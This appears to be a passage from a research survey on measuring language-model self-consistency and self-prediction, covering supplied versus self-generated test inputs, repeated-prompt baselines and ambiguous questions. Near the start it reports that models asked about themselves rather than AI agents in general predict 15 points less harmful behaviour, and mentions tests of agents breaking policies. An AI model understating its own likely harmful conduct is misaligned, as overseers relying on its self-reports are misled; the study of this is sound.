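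A model whose answers rarely change can score well by always predicting no change, so Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common outcome. By this measure, current models had a limited ability to predict their own behaviour, and it did not simply increase with general ability. Training improved it in three open models. However, a trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did, so the improvement need not come from any special access a model has to itself. Another pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction.

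The difference between these results may come from the tasks. A model can predict an early word of its answer using much of the computation that would produce the answer, but to predict whether an extra sentence would change the result, it would have to work through both versions of the problem. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Binder and colleagues' result is consistent with a model simulating its own response rather than observing its internal states.

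Models are also poor at predicting their behaviour across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer when a user objects. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine sets of tasks. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with a model's measured behaviour:

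| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model and questions, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Some behaviour is similar in all models, which leaves little for self-knowledge to add. Models differed most on two tests of whether an agent breaks a policy. On those tests, the question about the model itself predicted its behaviour better than the general one, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 against −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' predictions about themselves matched that model's behaviour about as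 well or better, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21.

The one clear effect of asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general was to lower their predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

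## Why supplied inputs and a model's own outputs give different measurements

A consistency test needs some text and a way to decide how the pieces of text are related. The experimenter can provide both, leave the second to the tested model, or have the model write the text as well:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the text | Who decides how the items are related | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
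| Supplied inputs with fixed relations, as in BECEL | An experimenter or a program | People or a rule of logic | The model's answers conflict, provided the relation is right |
| Supplied inputs with relations judged by the model, as in Wu and Last's test | An experimenter or a program | The tested model | The model's answers conflict, but its judgement of the relation may be the wrong one |
| Inputs built from the model's own output, as when a model checks its own sum | The tested model | The follow-up question, a program or another reader | The output and the later answer don't fit, or the reader misunderstood the output |

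### How the choice of text affects the result

Supplied inputs can include sentences that the tested model would almost never write, such as "A dog is hosting an event" from Minervini and Riedel's search. A model's own outputs are texts to which it assigned high probability. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the models always chose the most likely next word. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 2% of the texts it tends to write and on 30% of other texts. A test on its own outputs would correctly measure a rate of about 2%, while a test on a supplied set drawn equally from both groups would correctly measure 16%.

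The difference can also be in the opposite direction, because a model's outputs include its mistakes. If a model answers 5 to 2 × 3, it then has to continue from a false statement, which an experimenter would rarely supply by accident. Sometimes the source of the text matters little. For example, ChatGPT changed its answer about as often on paraphrases it had written itself as on paraphrases from QuillBot.

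An experimenter who swaps two captions can decide in advance which labels would conflict, but someone has to interpret a model's free-text output before checking it for conflicts. Chen and colleagues avoided interpreting free text in their prediction test by using multiple choice, but the model still had to reply with a letter. If the right option was "notable figures whose" and the model wrote "notable people whose" instead of the letter, it got no credit. They therefore describe their scores as a lower bound. On the geography questions, they checked only that the full translation contained the phrase's translation, which gives an upper bound.

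Another option is to interpret the outputs with a second model. ConCoRD, a method from *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), uses an NLI model to estimate how a language model's answers are related, then uses the language model's more confident answers to override the others. But NLI models also contradict themselves, so an apparent conflict between two outputs may be an error by the NLI model.

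Own-output tests also give each model different items. Given a caption about two dogs, one model might write a cautious sentence, such as "There are animals outdoors", and another a more inventive one, such as "The dogs are racing home before the storm". The cautious sentence is easier to judge, so the model that wrote it may score higher without being more consistent. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4 and two versions of davinci often wrote identical continuations, so the researchers never used more than one of these models in the same question. Each of the three was therefore given a different set of options.

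### Passing one test and failing the other

Neither kind of consistency implies the other, as two invented models can show.

A model that labels every pair of sentences "contradiction" never breaks the symmetry rule. Even its conditional violation rate is zero, because the rule's "if" part holds for every pair. But the same model would reject every entailment it wrote. For example, if asked for a caption that follows from "Two dogs are running through a field", it might write "There are animals outdoors" and then label the pair a contradiction.

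The other model approves every answer it gives but ignores the word "incorrect" in yes-or-no questions. It names New Delhi as the capital of India, then says "yes" both when asked whether this is correct and when asked whether it is incorrect. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues asked for deliberately wrong answers to catch models that approve everything, but that test would not expose this model, because it could write "Mumbai" and then answer "no" when asked whether that is correct.

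Broader tests would reveal the faults in both models. Testing whether a sentence entails itself would catch the model that labels every pair a contradiction, and asking the other model about the negation of its own answer would reveal its inconsistency. But most studies test only a few relations on one kind of text, so a good score on supplied pairs can't replace a test on the model's own outputs, or vice versa.

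### Five meanings of "self-consistency"

Papers on both kinds of test often call what they measure "self-consistency". The term has at least five meanings:

- **Equal answers to equivalent prompts.** Chen and colleagues use this as their general definition.
- **No contradictions among a model's answers.** Wu and Last apply this to a model's NLI labels, whether or not the labels are correct. Lin and colleagues apply it to a model's internal reasoning, and *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, to its deductions.
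- **Agreement with its own outputs.** Chen and colleagues' hypothetical and compositional tests measure this.
- **Agreement between repeated answers.** *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of judge models, uses the term for how often a single run matches the majority verdict.
- **Majority voting.** Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, mentions "self-consistency sampling", a method that Wang and colleagues introduced to improve accuracy.

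Majority voting is a way to answer a question, not a measure of consistency. The model works through the same question several times, and its most common final answer is used. If each of five independent attempts has a 60% chance of being right, at least three will be right 68% of the time. Voting can help only if the attempts sometimes differ, so a model that benefits from it is inconsistent in at least one of the other senses.

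### Whether one definition covers both kinds of test

One could object that supplied inputs and a model's own outputs are just two ways to test one property. Chen and colleagues' general definition of consistency seems to cover both, and they prove that any model that meets it is also hypothetically consistent. In the proof, they treat "What would your response to 'What is the best movie of 2022?' be?" as equivalent to "What is the best movie of 2022?", so a model that meets the definition must give matching answers to the two questions.

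The proof is valid, but the equivalence is doubtful because one question is about the model and the other is about films. The difference matters when the model is wrong. For example, if it always answers 16 to 7 + 8, then "16" correctly predicts its response but is not the correct sum.

A model can satisfy the general definition and still fail Chen and colleagues' test of compositional consistency, because the test also requires a correct answer to the part. For example, a model that replies "0" to every prompt satisfies the definition. Given (2 × 3) + 3, it answers 0 to 2 × 3, 0 to the whole expression, and 0 to 0 + 3, the expression with its own answer substituted for 2 × 3. The final answers match, but the test counts this as inconsistent because 2 × 3 is not 0.

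The definition also leaves out many of the logical rules used with supplied inputs. It covers symmetry, because "Does A contradict B?" and "Does B contradict A?" mean the same thing. But a question and its negation have different meanings, so a model can answer "yes" to both without violating the definition. The definition doesn't cover transitivity either, because that rule also connects sentences with different meanings.

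Even when a definition of consistency covers both supplied inputs and a model's own outputs, the failure rates measured on the two aren't interchangeable. The definition applies to all possible prompts, but each test uses only some of them. A model that fully met the definition would pass both kinds of test, but real models fail, and they may fail often on supplied sentences and rarely on their own, or the reverse.

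### Repeating the identical prompt

Both kinds of test need a baseline, because a model's answers can differ by chance. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time to both a question and a rewording of it. The rewording has no effect, yet two independent answers will differ in 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of trials. Similarly, suppose a model answers a sum with 15 in 80% of attempts and with 16 in the rest. If it later checks its own answer and accepts only the one it would give at that moment, it will reject its own answer 32% of the time. Repeating the identical prompt shows how often answers differ without any change of wording or task.

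Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero, but its answers can still vary between runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, and that the number of other requests on a server can also affect the result. Akimitsu adds that the temperature setting has no effect on DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's reasoning models.

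Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each in four versions, and repeated every prompt five times. On average, the models changed their final answer 0.6 to 0.7 times per five runs, depending on the version. Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem lowered accuracy by 12 points but barely affected how often the models changed their answers, so they often repeated the same wrong answer.

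The baseline also depends on how one defines consistency. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports that ChatGPT was consistent on 73% of more than 700 research hypotheses when researchers asked about each one ten times. If consistency means ten identical answers, a 3% chance of a different answer each time would produce about that figure, since 0.97 to the tenth power is 0.74.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks such as changing a flight booking. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Average scores were low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned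 full credit in at least one of five runs on 36 tasks, but in all five on only 15. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 47 and 9 tasks, respectively.

*Reliability without Validity* allows a direct comparison with a change to the input. Judge models compared two answers to a question, and the researchers both repeated the prompt and swapped the order of the answers. If at most one run per item departs from the majority, two identical runs disagree twice as often as a single run disagrees with the majority. The middle column uses this to estimate the baseline on MT-Bench, a standard set of questions for chatbots:

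| Judge model | Two identical runs disagree (estimate) | Verdict changes when the order is swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of these models on identical prompts but by far the most sensitive to order. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, chance alone could explain almost all the changes. The estimate would overstate the role of chance if the researchers took a majority verdict for each order before comparing the orders.

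A baseline from one study does not reliably apply to another. *Reliability without Validity* measured agreement between repeated runs on MT-Bench with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its judges scored from 0.92 to 0.99. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), which also used MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 scored 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51.

Free text varies more than verdicts do, but differently worded outputs can still give the same answer. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the share of distinct outputs from GPT-4o-mini was 0.24 for identical prompts at temperature zero and 0.57 for altered ones. These figures therefore don't measure how often the model contradicted itself.

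### Questions with two right answers

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, applied two measures of consistency to the same task. They gave OpenAI's models number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is 4x + 3, but with 15 if the rule combines the binary digits of 3x and 3. A model continued the sequence in one prompt and wrote its rule as code in another. A program then checked whether the rule produced the continuation, so nobody had to interpret free text.

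| Model | Rule fits continuation | Expected if valid answers were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

Bartsch and colleagues also showed each model its own rule and continuation and asked whether the two were consistent. The two older models answered "yes" too often, and GPT-4 did so far too rarely. GPT-4's rules and continuations were consistent most often, but scoring them by its own judgements would have given a much lower figure.

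Comparing the agreement with random choice may make it look more impressive than it is. A model could prefer ordinary rules such as 4x + 3 to unusual ones. If it had two options and independently chose the ordinary one 90% of the time in each prompt, its answers would match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, the same as GPT-4's figure. Bartsch and colleagues did not measure how often answers to identical prompts differed, though they acknowledge that the models' answers varied even at temperature zero.

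They also found that when davinci-003 continued a sequence, it almost always assigned higher probabilities to the other valid continuations than to any wrong one. They conclude that consistent answers do not show that a model has settled on a single answer internally.

### What the tests say about stable beliefs

Bartsch and colleagues note that much research on consistency assumes that language models have beliefs, which is disputed. If a stable belief must at least survive repeating and rewording the question, a model that often changes its answer to an identical prompt has no stable belief about that answer. It may still have a stable degree of confidence. A model could give "yes" a probability of 80% every time and still answer "no" in a fifth of its attempts. For the sequence 7, 11, 15, a model can reasonably divide its probability between 15 and 19 as the next number. If it continues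 with 19 and later gives the rule for 15, it has not contradicted itself, because both answers are valid.

Failures on supplied inputs with fixed relations can be good evidence that a model lacks a stable belief, if the question has one reading and one right answer and the model fails more often than it does when the same prompt is repeated. Success is weaker evidence that the model has a belief, since the invented model that labels everything a contradiction also passes a symmetry test. When the tested model is asked how two sentences are related, a failure shows that its answers cannot all be true. But the model may have a stable belief about each sentence and be wrong only about how they are related.

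A model may approve its own output because a belief guides both its writing and its judging, or just because it favours familiar-sounding text in both roles. Training for agreement makes these explanations harder to tell apart. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that closing the gap between writing and judging would make models report their "underlying beliefs" more consistently. But their method, RankAlign, trains a model's judgements to follow its writing probabilities, so agreement after training is not evidence that the model had a belief beforehand.
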